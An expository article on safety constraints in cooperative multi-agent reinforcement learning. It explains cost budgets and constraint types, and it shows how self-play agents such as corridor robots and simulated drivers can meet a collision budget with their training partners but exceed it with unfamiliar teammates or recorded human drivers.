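# Safety constraint violations when cooperative agents meet teammates unseen in training

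## Cooperative agents, safety constraints and unfamiliar teammates

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots, vehicles or programs, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Cooperative agents share one reward, a number that measures how well the team is doing its task. Reward alone is a poor guide when agents can harm each other or people nearby, so designers often add a safety constraint, such as a limit on collisions. The agents usually train together, and designers usually check whether they meet the constraint with that same team.

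Once deployed, an agent may have to work with a teammate from a separate training run, another company's product or a person. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of autonomous vehicles from several firms, which meet in new traffic situations every day although the firms had no chance to coordinate beforehand. A collision limit that held for the training team may not hold when an agent works with an unfamiliar teammate.

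### The game, the cost and the budget

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the usual model of a cooperative team whose members each see only part of the world, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). At each step, the world is in some state $s$, and each agent $i$ gets an observation $o_i$ and picks an action $a_i$ at the same time as the others. The state and the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ determine the probabilities of the next state, and the team receives a single shared reward, $R(s,a)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Hu and colleagues call this model a partially observed cooperative Markov game.

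An agent's policy $\pi_i$ maps its own history of observations and actions to probabilities for its next action. The joint policy $\pi$ consists of one policy per agent, and the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. Agent 1's choice therefore cannot depend on agent 2's simultaneous choice or on anything that only agent 2 has seen. The goal of training is to find the joint policy with the highest return $J_R(\pi)$, the expected discounted sum of rewards.

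A constrained Markov game adds a second number to each step. Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, write it as a cost $c(s,a)$, which the team pays when something unsafe happens, and set a cost budget $d$ for the episode:

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d.$$

The aim is then the highest return among the joint policies that meet this condition, which the literature calls feasible.

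One could instead subtract a penalty for each collision from the reward, but then someone has to decide in advance how many deliveries a collision is worth. With a budget, the training procedure can find this weighting, usually by the Lagrangian method, which maximises $J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)$ and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ during training. The multiplier grows while the team is over budget and shrinks towards zero once it is under (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024, *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*).

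This can make a very large difference to cost. On simulated locomotion tasks, Patel and Truong measured a mean cost per episode at the end of training of about 525 for MAPPO, a standard algorithm with no constraint, and about 1.5 for the same algorithm with a Lagrangian penalty. Both figures are for teams whose members had trained together.

The expected cost $J_C$ is a function of the whole joint policy, so it is undefined for a single agent unless its teammates are also specified.

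### What a limit on cost can mean

A limit on expected cost allows some accidents. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and costs are not discounted, a team can collide in one episode out of ten and still satisfy a limit of $d = 0.1$. In addition to the mean cost, Patel and Truong define a violation rate, the share of test episodes whose individual cost exceeds $d$. The team in this example has a violation rate of 10 per cent.

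Stricter limits apply to single episodes. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a probabilistic constraint, which requires the chance that the total cost exceeds a threshold to stay below some small $\epsilon$. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the limiting case, the almost-sure constraint, which requires the total to stay within the threshold with probability 1. McMahan (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Equilibria in Polynomial Time*, goes further and requires the running total to stay within the budget at every step, again with probability 1. If costs are never negative and there is no discounting, McMahan's condition is equivalent to the almost-sure one, because the running total is highest at the end. The two differ when an agent can regain some of its budget, as a vehicle does by recharging.

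Instantaneous constraints also exist, and they restrict the state, action or cost separately at each time step. An example is "the robots never touch", which is the kind of constraint most people have in mind when they call a system safe. The meaning of "constraint violation" therefore depends on the type of constraint. A policy violates an expected-cost limit when its average cost exceeds the limit, $J_C(\pi) > d$, whereas entering a forbidden state even once violates a hard constraint.

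McMahan notes that a policy that satisfies an expectation constraint can break an anytime constraint by an arbitrary amount, so evidence that a team meets the first does not show that it meets the second. For example, a team with cost 0 in 99 episodes and cost 100 in the hundredth has the same mean cost as a team with cost 1 in every episode.

Conversely, a cap on the cost at each step sometimes guarantees that a policy also meets a cumulative limit. *MDPO* (2026), a paper on dexterous control, compares the policies that satisfy a cumulative limit $\bar{c}$ with those that satisfy a cap $\bar{D}$ on the cost at any step. In general the two sets overlap, but neither contains the other. If $\bar{D} \le (1-\gamma)\,\bar{c}$, however, every policy that satisfies the cap also satisfies the cumulative limit, because a discounted sum of terms no larger than $\bar{D}$ cannot exceed $\bar{D}/(1-\gamma)$.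 With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cumulative limit of 10, the cap has to be 0.1 or lower.

Strict constraints also make policies harder to compute. McMahan proves that just finding a joint policy that meets an anytime constraint is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm does it efficiently in the worst case. This holds even in two-player zero-sum games.

### Whose cost it is

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent its own costs and limits. The $j$-th cost of agent $i$, $C^i_j(s, a^i)$, depends on the state and that agent's own action, and the team is feasible only if every agent stays within all its limits. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a widely used set of test environments, adopts the same form. Aydeniz and colleagues object that safety in a cooperative team is a property of the whole team, because a collision between two members can make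 all of them fail. Their costs depend on the joint action, and one limit covers the whole team.

A head-on collision shows the difference. Whether robot 1 crashes depends on what robot 2 does in the same step, so a cost that takes robot 1's action as input but not robot 2's cannot reflect the crash until the next step, when the state contains two damaged robots. Gu and colleagues defend this delay as realistic, giving the example of a car that runs a red light. It may hit nobody, but the traffic it disrupts can cause hazards soon after. The team form seems more natural for collisions, and the $c(s,a)$ above has that form.

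The choice between individual and team limits depends partly on team size. Individual limits let each agent estimate its costs from local information, so the estimator does not grow with the team. A team limit needs an estimator that takes in every agent's observations and actions. This estimator grows quickly as agents are added, but Aydeniz and colleagues report that it is usually more accurate.

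*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a middle course, splitting a global constraint into local ones. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a recent example, keeps one shared constraint but attributes the cost unequally to individual agents. Joint constraints are hard to satisfy even without unfamiliar teammates. In one *SafeDiSTL* test, a team moves a package past obstacles, and a run is a "safe success" only if the package arrives without touching one. *SafeDiSTL* had the highest safe-success rates of the methods compared, at 35.6 per cent with one obstacle, 16.2 with two and 3.5 with three.

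Even when each agent has its own safety limit, whether it stays within that limit still depends on its teammates. The expectation in agent $i$'s constraint is taken over everyone's policy, because the others' actions affect the states that agent $i$ will face. Gu and colleagues point out that joint actions can be hazardous even if each agent is locally safe, as when two cars both decide to cross an unprotected junction, neither aware of the other. McMahan likewise observes, in discussing algorithms, that whether one player's action is feasible generally depends on what the others choose.

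### Training together, acting apart

When each member of a team sees only its own surroundings, the team learns to respect a joint limit mostly by having more information in training than it will have later. This approach is called centralised training with decentralised execution, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant paradigm in cooperative multi-agent learning. Amato remarks that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it. He includes any use during learning of information that will be missing when the agents act: the true state, the other agents' policies, the parameters of their networks, or an estimate of the value of a joint action.

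Each agent typically has an actor, a network that picks actions from local observations. A critic, a network that estimates future reward from a given situation, guides the updates to the actors during training. It may take in the whole state and every agent's actions. Constrained methods such as Patel and Truong's add another critic that predicts cost. After training, the critics are discarded and only the actors are deployed.

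A deployed agent therefore lacks several things that were available during training. It does not have its teammate's observations or history, and without the teammate's policy it cannot look up what the teammate would do in a given situation. Because all agents move at once, it also does not know what action the teammate is taking now. Some systems restore a little of this information through messages, which help only teammates that can read them. For example, Patel and Truong's agents post warnings to a shared blackboard when they predict danger.

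None of this matters much when the teammates are the ones from training, because the agent's policy has already adjusted to whatever regularities they have. Hu and colleagues treat this as the defining feature of the standard setting, where agents play with their training partners, and distinguish it sharply from play between agents that have not trained together.

### Familiar and unfamiliar teammates

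Self-play means training or testing an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it trained beside. Cross-play means testing it with partners from separate training runs. The notation here follows Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. If two independent runs of one algorithm produce the two-agent joint policies $\pi^{(1)}$ and $\pi^{(2)}$, the self-play value of the first run is $J(\pi^{(1)}_1, \pi^{(1)}_2)$. Pairing the first agent from that run with the second agent from the other gives a cross-play value, $J(\pi^{(1)}_1, \pi^{(2)}_2)$. The cross-play value can be much lower because each run may settle on a different convention, which is one of several equally good ways to coordinate and works only if all teammates follow it.

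Treutlein and colleagues define $J$ as expected return. Replacing it with expected cost, $J_C$, and swapping partners in the same way gives the cross-play cost, which is needed to support a claim about safety with unfamiliar teammates. Much of the coordination literature reports only the return.

Two research problems deal with teammates whose policies played no part in an agent's training. The older is ad hoc teamwork. In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build a single agent that can collaborate well with teammates it has never met, including legacy systems that nobody can change. They proposed testing a candidate agent by substituting it for a random member of a team that is competent at the task and recording the team's score. The test is repeated with many teams and tasks, and candidates are compared by their total scores. Suggested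 scores include time to reach the goal, discounted reward and goals scored. A collision affects the total only if the score is designed to count it, and good results with other teams can hide a disaster with one.

Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, define ad hoc teamwork by three assumptions. The agents do not coordinate beforehand. The designer controls one agent, often called the ego agent, and cannot change the policies of the others. All the agents share an objective, though some may have further aims that do not conflict with it. The ego agent may know something about its teammates in advance, and it may learn about them during the task.

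Hu and colleagues introduced zero-shot coordination, in which several designers independently build agents that will meet for the first time in play. The designers may agree on a learning algorithm, but they cannot coordinate on the strategies it produces. The agents train separately, meet once, and get no further training after that. Treutlein and colleagues later proposed a stricter interpretation, in which the designers may share high-level ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds.

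Mirsky and colleagues classify zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards. This is fair with respect to rewards but omits a difference in the teammates. In ad hoc teamwork, the ego agent must adapt to whatever teammates it is given, whether they are good or bad at adapting, whereas in zero-shot coordination all the agents have prepared to meet strangers.

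The best behaviour for ad hoc teamwork can differ completely from the best behaviour for zero-shot coordination, as Treutlein and colleagues show by analysing a small game from Hu and colleagues. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Partners trained by self-play have each settled on some lever worth 1, so an ad hoc agent paired with them can do no better than guess among the nine, which scores about 0.11 on average. Two agents built for zero-shot coordination both choose the tenth lever and score 0.9 every time.

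For safety, the assumption that partners have prepared in the same way is questionable. A car maker cannot count on this from other firms, let alone pedestrians. Results from zero-shot coordination apply where the assumption holds, and the ad hoc teamwork problem describes other cases more closely.

### Two robots in a corridor

Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each keeps left, keeps right or waits. They choose at the same time, without exchanging messages. Left and right are from each robot's own point of view, so if both keep left, they pass on opposite sides of the corridor, but if one keeps left and the other keeps right, they collide. This example is adapted from Treutlein and colleagues, who mention robots that avoid each other by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down.

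| | Robot 2 keeps left | Robot 2 keeps right | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 keeps left** | pass, cost 0 | collide, cost 1 | pass, cost 0 |
| **Robot 1 keeps right** | collide, cost 1 | pass, cost 0 | pass, cost 0 |
| **Robot 1 waits** | pass, cost 0 | pass, cost 0 | no progress, cost 0 |

The team earns a reward when the robots get past each other and no reward when both wait. A collision has cost 1 and every other outcome has cost 0, so the expected cost of an encounter equals the probability of a collision. The budget $d$ is therefore the highest collision probability that the constraint allows.

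## How self-play ties an agent to its training partner

Before training, the two robots in the corridor have no reason to prefer either side. After a self-play run they almost always keep to the same side, and another run may settle on the opposite one. No single training step looks like a mistake, because each update makes the pair slightly better at getting past each other.

### How a small lean becomes a habit

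Leave waiting aside for now, and let a pass earn a reward of 1 and a collision 0. If robot 1 keeps left with probability $p$ and robot 2 with probability $q$, the expected reward is

$$J_R = pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Policy-gradient methods, which most of the studies below use, nudge each policy in the direction that raises expected reward. Suppose robot 1's policy depends on one adjustable number, $\theta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The slope that drives its update is

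$$\frac{\partial J_R}{\partial \theta} = p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

The direction in which each robot's policy shifts depends only on its partner. If robot 2 keeps left more than half the time, robot 1 shifts towards left, and vice versa. If both kept left half the time, neither policy would move. But networks start from random weights and learn from random samples, so left or right soon gains a small lead. Suppose both robots keep left 52 per cent of the time. Keeping left then succeeds 52 per cent of the time and keeping right 48, so both policies shift left, and the advantage is larger at the next update. If the robots lean in opposite directions at first, both end up on the side with the stronger lean.

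The robots then explore less and less. Once both keep left 99 per cent of the time, robot 1 tries keeping right in one encounter out of a hundred, and 99 per cent of those attempts end in a collision. Training therefore steadily discourages keeping right, even though the robots would do just as well if both kept right. They can discover this only if both try it in the same encounter, which happens once in 10,000 encounters. Meanwhile, the pair's collision probability has fallen from about 50 per cent to about 2 per cent, and it continues to fall.

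*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar game. Two players score 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and they lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses a third, safe action, they score 1. The best self-play policies are the two that score 2. Partners from runs that settled on different actions score −2 together, so the average across pairings from many runs is 0, less than the 1 they would get by playing safe.

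Designers can keep agents exploring with an entropy bonus, a term in the update that favours spreading probability over several actions. Forkel and colleagues prove that with a large enough bonus, training reaches the same joint policy from every starting point, so agents from separate runs are fully compatible. The proof assumes that the policy is a table of probabilities and that training follows the exact gradient.

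They also tested the idea with neural networks in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must hint to one another, for a team score of up to 25. The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm, and always took their most likely action after training. With a bonus coefficient of 0.01, four-player teams averaged 24.59 in self-play and 0.31 in cross-play. With 0.05, the averages were 24.34 and 24.10. In Hanabi, runs therefore seem to become incompatible because exploration ends early, rather than because of self-play as such. But in Yokai, another cooperative test environment, the gap closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

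Without an entropy bonus, policies tend to become nearly deterministic. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a PPO agent for a competitive card game often gave its most likely move a probability above 90 per cent, even at ambiguous points such as the first trick.

### Wrong convention or unfamiliar state

An agent learns only from the situations that it and its partner create. As the partner's behaviour becomes less varied, the agent learns from a narrower range of situations, which causes two separate faults.

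Suppose a robot from a training run that settled on passing on the left meets one from a run that settled on passing on the right. Each does what it has practised thousands of times in a familiar situation, and they collide because their conventions conflict. Further practice with their old partners would only entrench those conventions.

Now suppose the new partner does follow the convention and keeps left, but stops halfway at an odd angle. The training partner never did that, so the state is unfamiliar to the ego agent. Its network still produces an action, but no reward or cost has ever corrected its output for this situation, and the agent may drive straight into the obstacle.

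The two faults need different fixes. Training with random starting positions, noise and more varied corridors makes more states familiar to the robot, but does not determine whether it should pass on the left or the right. Information about which side the partner keeps to solves that problem, though it does not help a robot that has never seen a partner stop at an angle. A clash of conventions often leads quickly to positions that neither robot met in training, so it is rarely possible to tell from a collision count alone which fault was responsible.

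### The evidence on reward

The classic demonstration uses a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn reward for each soup they deliver. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) paired self-play agents with a human proxy, a network trained to copy recorded human play. The agents scored far lower with the proxy than with copies of themselves. In a test with 60 people, an agent trained with a different model of human play outscored the self-play agents in three of five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two.

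In one ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually allowed for only clockwise or only anticlockwise movement in any given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the agents often collided with them and kept colliding until the person gave way. The collisions seem to come from a clash of conventions, but the evidence is the researchers' impression of the games, not a count. A collision in *Overcooked* also only wastes time. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) later reported that, in the same kitchen, the self-play convention worked well in half of the situations where conventions differ. People seem to follow a mixture of conventions, so replacing the agent's habit with the opposite one would not have solved the problem.

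Carroll and colleagues considered whether unfamiliar states could explain the whole loss. One of their agents, a planner, recomputed the best joint plan after every step, so it did not need to have seen a state before. It also did much worse with the human proxy, apparently because it planned for a partner who moves optimally and people are slower. A wrong assumption about the partner is therefore enough to cause a loss. Carroll and colleagues left open whether training on a much wider range of states would recover most of the reward.

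Later work gives this possibility some support. The method in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) outscored earlier methods when paired with human proxies in the same five kitchens. But it varies both partners and environments, so its success does not show which of the two mattered.

Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, measured how an agent's score with a new partner depends on that partner's similarity to its training partner. They had agents play Hanabi with test partners and recorded how often the training partner would have taken the same action as the test partner. They trained 30 agents, ten with each of three algorithms, and played 10,000 games with each of the 900 pairings. The correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.874 to 0.905, depending on the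 algorithm. The figure of 900 implies that each agent also played with itself, at a similarity of 1, which probably strengthens the correlation.

A dissimilar partner both breaks the convention and takes the game into unfamiliar situations, so this correlation cannot separate the two faults. A second experiment by Yu and colleagues is slightly more informative. Late in training, they replaced one in five of the partner's actions with a random one. The average cross-play score between runs of the same algorithm rose from 7.70 to 11.38 for one algorithm and from 13.55 to 15.72 for another, while the third algorithm's score barely changed. Random actions follow no particular convention, so the gains probably came from practice in unfamiliar situations or from relying less on the partner's hints.

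*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) found that a Hanabi agent trained without human data scored worse the more strongly human data had shaped its partner's policy.

By contrast, *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (LeRoy and Kolb, 2025) found no drop in average reward when agents worked with an unfamiliar teammate. The study used HeMAC, an environment where observers spot moving targets and drones chase them. Agents trained by independent PPO, in which each agent learns separately, averaged a reward of 125 with their usual teammates and 129 when an agent trained by an unfamiliar algorithm replaced one of the team. Rotating the teammates during training raised the average to 175, but the difference was not statistically significant. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that teammates who are still learning keep changing, which stops an agent from settling into habits that suit only one partner.

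This is weak evidence that self-play agents generalise. The standard deviations were larger than the averages, so the study could have missed a sizeable loss, and it held out only one type of teammate. The explanation should also apply to Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi agents, whose partners kept changing during training too, yet some of those teams scored almost nothing in cross-play. Perhaps HeMAC has fewer incompatible ways to cooperate. How much an agent depends on its partner clearly varies with the task.

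All of these studies measured reward, so none of them shows how often an unfamiliar partner leads to an unsafe outcome.

### Self-play drivers among recorded humans

Driving studies count collisions. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) trained driving policies in Nocturne, a simulator that recreates nine-second traffic scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. In self-play, one policy controlled every vehicle. In the test with humans, it controlled one randomly chosen vehicle while the others replayed their recorded movements. The scenes were identical, so the comparison isolates the effect of changing the other drivers.

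On the 200 scenes used in training, plain self-play drivers collided 3.97 per cent of the time when driving with copies of themselves and 24.20 per cent of the time with recorded human drivers. The paper describes this as an increase "exceeding 20%", meaning percentage points; the rate grew about sixfold. On 10,000 new scenes, the same change of partners raised the collision rate from 8.94 to 27.30 per cent. These averages understate the problem in busy traffic, because more than 70 per cent of the recorded vehicles never cross another's path. Where paths did cross, plain self-play drivers collided 40 to 65 per cent of the time.

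The partner swap does not explain all of these collisions. Cornelisse and Vinitsky also trained a driver among the recorded human drivers, and it still collided 12.55 per cent of the time on the training scenes, about half the self-play driver's rate. Some collisions come from the simulation itself. When a vehicle repeated the human driver's actions, rounded to the steering and acceleration values that the simulator allows, it collided in 4.3 per cent of cases.

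The training reward was also very sparse. A driver earned 1 for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise. The simulator removed crashed vehicles, so a driver that crashed lost its chance to earn the reward but received no separate penalty.

### A penalty for departing from human driving

The remedy in this paper, human-regularised PPO, uses a little human data to influence which habits self-play forms. First, a network learns to imitate human drivers by predicting their next action from what they could observe. This is behavioural cloning, and the resulting policy $\tau$, called the anchor, then stays fixed. Next, a new policy $\pi$ learns by self-play, with a penalty for differing from the anchor. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the situations that the new policy visits:

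$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \tau(a) \log \frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

The penalty is zero when the policies agree, and it becomes very large if $\pi$ almost rules out an action that human drivers often take. A weight $\beta$ sets its strength relative to the reward.

In the corridor, a small weight can be enough because the penalty outweighs the reward while neither robot prefers a side, which is when chance would otherwise pick the convention. Suppose people keep left 90 per cent of the time and $\beta$ is 0.075. When robot 1 has no preference yet, the penalty pushes it towards left with a strength of $0.075 \times (0.9 - 0.5) = 0.03$. The reward pushes with a strength of $0.25\,(2q-1)$, which is close to zero while robot 2 has no preference either. To cancel the penalty, robot 2 would already have to keep right 56 per cent of the time ($q = 0.56$).

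For agents trained with 30 minutes of human driving data and a weight of 0.06, the collision rate on the training scenes rose only from 2.98 per cent in self-play to 10.10 per cent among recorded humans. On new scenes, it rose from 6.40 to 14.65 per cent. After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky attributed the improvement to the agents driving more like the recorded humans and leaving larger gaps between vehicles.

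In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at far greater scale, under the name spiced self-play. They trained for 20 billion steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, with a reward of −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They also reported at-fault collisions separately, counting a collision as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front at the moment of impact and the policy's vehicle was moving towards it. The table gives the percentage of test runs with each outcome on 10,000 new scenes.

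| Human data behind the anchor | Collisions in self-play | Collisions among recorded humans | At-fault collisions among recorded humans | Off-road among recorded humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain self-play) | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The strongest evidence for the method is that 30 minutes of human data cut the rate of at-fault collisions by two thirds. However, off-road events more than doubled, from 0.6 to 1.4 per cent. The share of runs that reached the goal with neither a collision nor an off-road event barely changed, from 96.7 per cent without human data to 96.8 per cent with 30 minutes of it. At that amount of data, the anchor mostly replaced collisions with off-road events. With 30 hours of data, the share reached 97.6 per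 cent.

With only 10 minutes of data, total collisions rose to 3.9 per cent while at-fault collisions fell. The rate of collisions that were not the policy's fault (the difference between the two columns) grew from 0.6 to 2.5 per cent, probably because anchored drivers are slower and recorded vehicles behind them do not brake. The margins of error are around half a point, so the rise in the total could be partly due to chance. The anchor also drove poorly on its own. Among recorded humans, the 10-minute version finished only about 24 per cent of its runs cleanly, and the 30-minute version 37 per cent.

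The at-fault measure also misses some crashes that the policy causes. If the policy cuts in front of another car and is hit from behind, the crash is not counted as its fault. Total collisions are the safer figure to use for a constraint on joint outcomes.

The anchor seems to make the remaining crashes milder. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated that the impact changed the vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour in 23.3 per cent of the plain driver's at-fault crashes and 2.0 per cent of the anchored driver's. The exact figures need some caution, because the plain driver's reported average change, 2.10 metres per second, is too low to fit the reported share of severe crashes.

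Imitation alone did worse than self-play with an anchor. A model that learned only from 52 days of human driving collided in 4.4 per cent of runs alongside recorded human drivers and in 6.1 per cent when it controlled every vehicle.

Designers can also write the desired habits into the reward. Cornelisse and colleagues cite GIGAFLOW, a self-play system that produced cautious, natural-looking driving without human data. They say this took nine individually tuned reward terms and random variation of the simulated conditions. They consider such tuning laborious and fragile, though they are comparing it with their own method.

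### Which fault the drivers have

The 2026 experiments also help to roughly separate the effect of unfamiliar states from that of mismatched habits. Cornelisse and colleagues varied the number of recorded scenes that supplied the roads, starting positions and goals for training. They tested the drivers among recorded humans on 200 difficult scenes with many crossing paths. Plain self-play drivers collided in 50.1 per cent of runs when trained on 10 scenes, 12.2 per cent when trained on 1,000 and 8.7 per cent when trained on 50,000. Adding a 30-minute anchor to training on 50,000 scenes reduced the rate to 6.0 per cent.

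Training on more scenes therefore removed most of the collisions without any imitation of human driving. Some of that gain is general skill, since a driver trained on 10 scenes also drives badly among copies of itself. Subtracting the at-fault rate in self-play from the at-fault rate among recorded humans gives a better measure of partner mismatch. With 50,000 training scenes, this gap was about 1.5 points for plain self-play and close to 0.2 for anchored drivers. The mismatch evidently persisted despite more varied scenes, but anchoring removed most of it.

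Plain drivers seem to differ from humans more in speed and spacing than in which side they pass on. They finished their trips in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for anchored drivers, and squeezed through narrow gaps. Their positions differed from the recorded humans' by about 13 metres along the road but only 2.4 metres sideways. Small gaps can be safe between copies of one policy because they react in the same way, but the same gaps become dangerous with a human driver who reacts later or differently.

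The reward may encourage this kind of habit. It favours quick arrival, so separate runs may all learn to hurry, and a cross-play test between them would not reveal the problem. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found that drivers from five separate runs succeeded about as often together as they did in self-play. But Cornelisse and colleagues list that work among methods that anchor self-play to human data. A shared anchor could explain why the runs were compatible, and the test did not include humans.

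### What recorded traffic can measure

Because recorded drivers do not react, the measured collision rate can be too high or too low. A real driver would often brake for a slow car or give way to a pushy one, as people did in *Overcooked*, so some collisions with recorded cars would not happen on a road. Real drivers can also create dangers that recorded ones cannot, such as when two cars swerve the same way to avoid each other.

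Some contacts are also physically unavoidable, because a recorded car may cut abruptly into the policy's lane. But these are unlikely to explain most of the plain driver's 2.1 per cent at-fault rate, because drivers that Cornelisse and colleagues trained directly among recorded humans had a rate of only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent when tested among them. Those drivers did worse in self-play, at 0.8 to 1.2 per cent, so training among recorded humans also ties drivers to their training partners.

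Cornelisse and colleagues ran one test with partners that respond. On the 200 difficult scenes, the other vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the one ahead. The at-fault rate was 3.8 per cent for plain self-play, 2.8 with a 30-minute anchor and 3.6 with a three-hour anchor. When the other vehicles instead followed recorded human driving on the same scenes, the rates were 4.9, 2.6 and 2.8 per cent. The anchor helped less, and less consistently, with reactive partners, although these partners also drove less like humans.

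Almost everything about the set-up changed between the two driving papers, so they don't measure progress over those two years.

| | Cornelisse and Vinitsky | Cornelisse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Nocturne | PufferDrive 2.0 |
| Training steps | 140 million | 20 billion |
| Training scenes | 200 | up to 50,000 |
| Direct penalty for a collision | none | −1 |
| Vehicle tested among recorded humans | one chosen at random | the car that made the recording |
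| Plain self-play, collisions in self-play (new scenes) | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| Plain self-play, collisions among recorded humans (new scenes) | 27.3% | 2.7% |

The collision rate among recorded humans in the later paper is a tenth of that in the earlier one, but in both papers it is roughly three times the self-play rate. The similar ratios may be a coincidence, since the later self-play figure has a margin of 0.4 percentage points. Neither paper trained its drivers under a cost budget. If each run with a collision had a cost of 1 and the budget were 0.02, the later paper's plain driver would have an expected cost of 0.010 among copies of itself, which is within the budget, and 0.027 among recorded humans, which exceeds it.

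## How a constraint that held in training fails with a new teammate

A driving policy trained by self-play can meet a collision budget of 0.02 among copies of itself and then exceed it among recorded human drivers, without the policy itself changing. The budget applies to the combined behavior of all the drivers, so meeting it with one group does not show that the policy will meet it with another.

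### Two safe pairs can make an unsafe one

Let $J_C(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the expected cost when agent 1 follows $\pi_1$ and agent 2 follows $\pi_2$, and let $d$ be the budget. If training runs A and B both end within the budget, then $J_C(\pi_1^{(A)}, \pi_2^{(A)}) \le d$ and $J_C(\pi_1^{(B)}, \pi_2^{(B)}) \le d$. Neither inequality bounds $J_C(\pi_1^{(A)}, \pi_2^{(B)})$, the expected cost when agent 1 from run A is paired with agent 2 from run B. To infer that this pair is also within the budget, the designers would need a set of policies for each agent, containing these two, such that every pairing is safe.

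In the corridor, no such lists can include both conventions. If the budget is 0.1 and waiting is not an option, robot 1 must keep left at least 90 per cent of the time to stay within the budget with a partner that always keeps left, but at most 10 per cent of the time with one that always keeps right. No policy can therefore stay within the budget with both partners. Waiting would be safe with either, but a robot that trains with a predictable partner has little reason to learn to wait.

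In *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024) call limits of this kind coupled constraints. For each agent, they define the set of policies that keep the team within its limits, and this set depends on all the other agents' policies.

### The cost cross-play matrix

Suppose a designer trains four pairs of corridor robots, one pair per run. The pairs in runs A and B learn to keep left, and those in runs C and D learn to keep right. The designer then pairs robot 1 from each run with robot 2 from every run and records the expected cost of each pairing.

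| | Robot 2 from A | Robot 2 from B | Robot 2 from C | Robot 2 from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 from A** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Robot 1 from B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Robot 1 from C** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 from D** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal contains the self-play costs, which are all zero. Of the 12 pairs that mix two runs, 8 collide. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) builds the same kind of matrix for return, by testing every pairing of independently trained agents without further learning. In a cost cross-play matrix, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is instead

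$$M_{ij} = J_C(\pi_1^{(i)}, \pi_2^{(j)}).$$

When robots from two training runs are paired, whether they collide can depend on which run each robot comes from. Suppose robot 1 keeps left and robot 2 waits in one run, while robot 1 waits and robot 2 keeps right in another. Robot 1 from the first run and robot 2 from the second will collide because both move. In the opposite pairing, both robots wait, so they violate no constraint but earn no reward.

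Three summaries of the entries off the diagonal are useful:

- The mean cost is the expected cost with a partner drawn at random from the other runs. In the corridor it is 8/12, or about 0.67.
- The share of pairs over budget is the fraction with $M_{ij} > d$. With $d = 0.1$, this is also 8 out of 12.
- The worst pair is the largest entry, which is 1.

The mean alone can mislead. If 11 of the 12 pairs never collided and the last one always did, the mean would be 0.083, within a budget of 0.1, but a customer who owned that last pair would see a crash at every meeting. A designer who plans to release one particular robot should also look at that robot's row, since the other rows describe robots that nobody will use.

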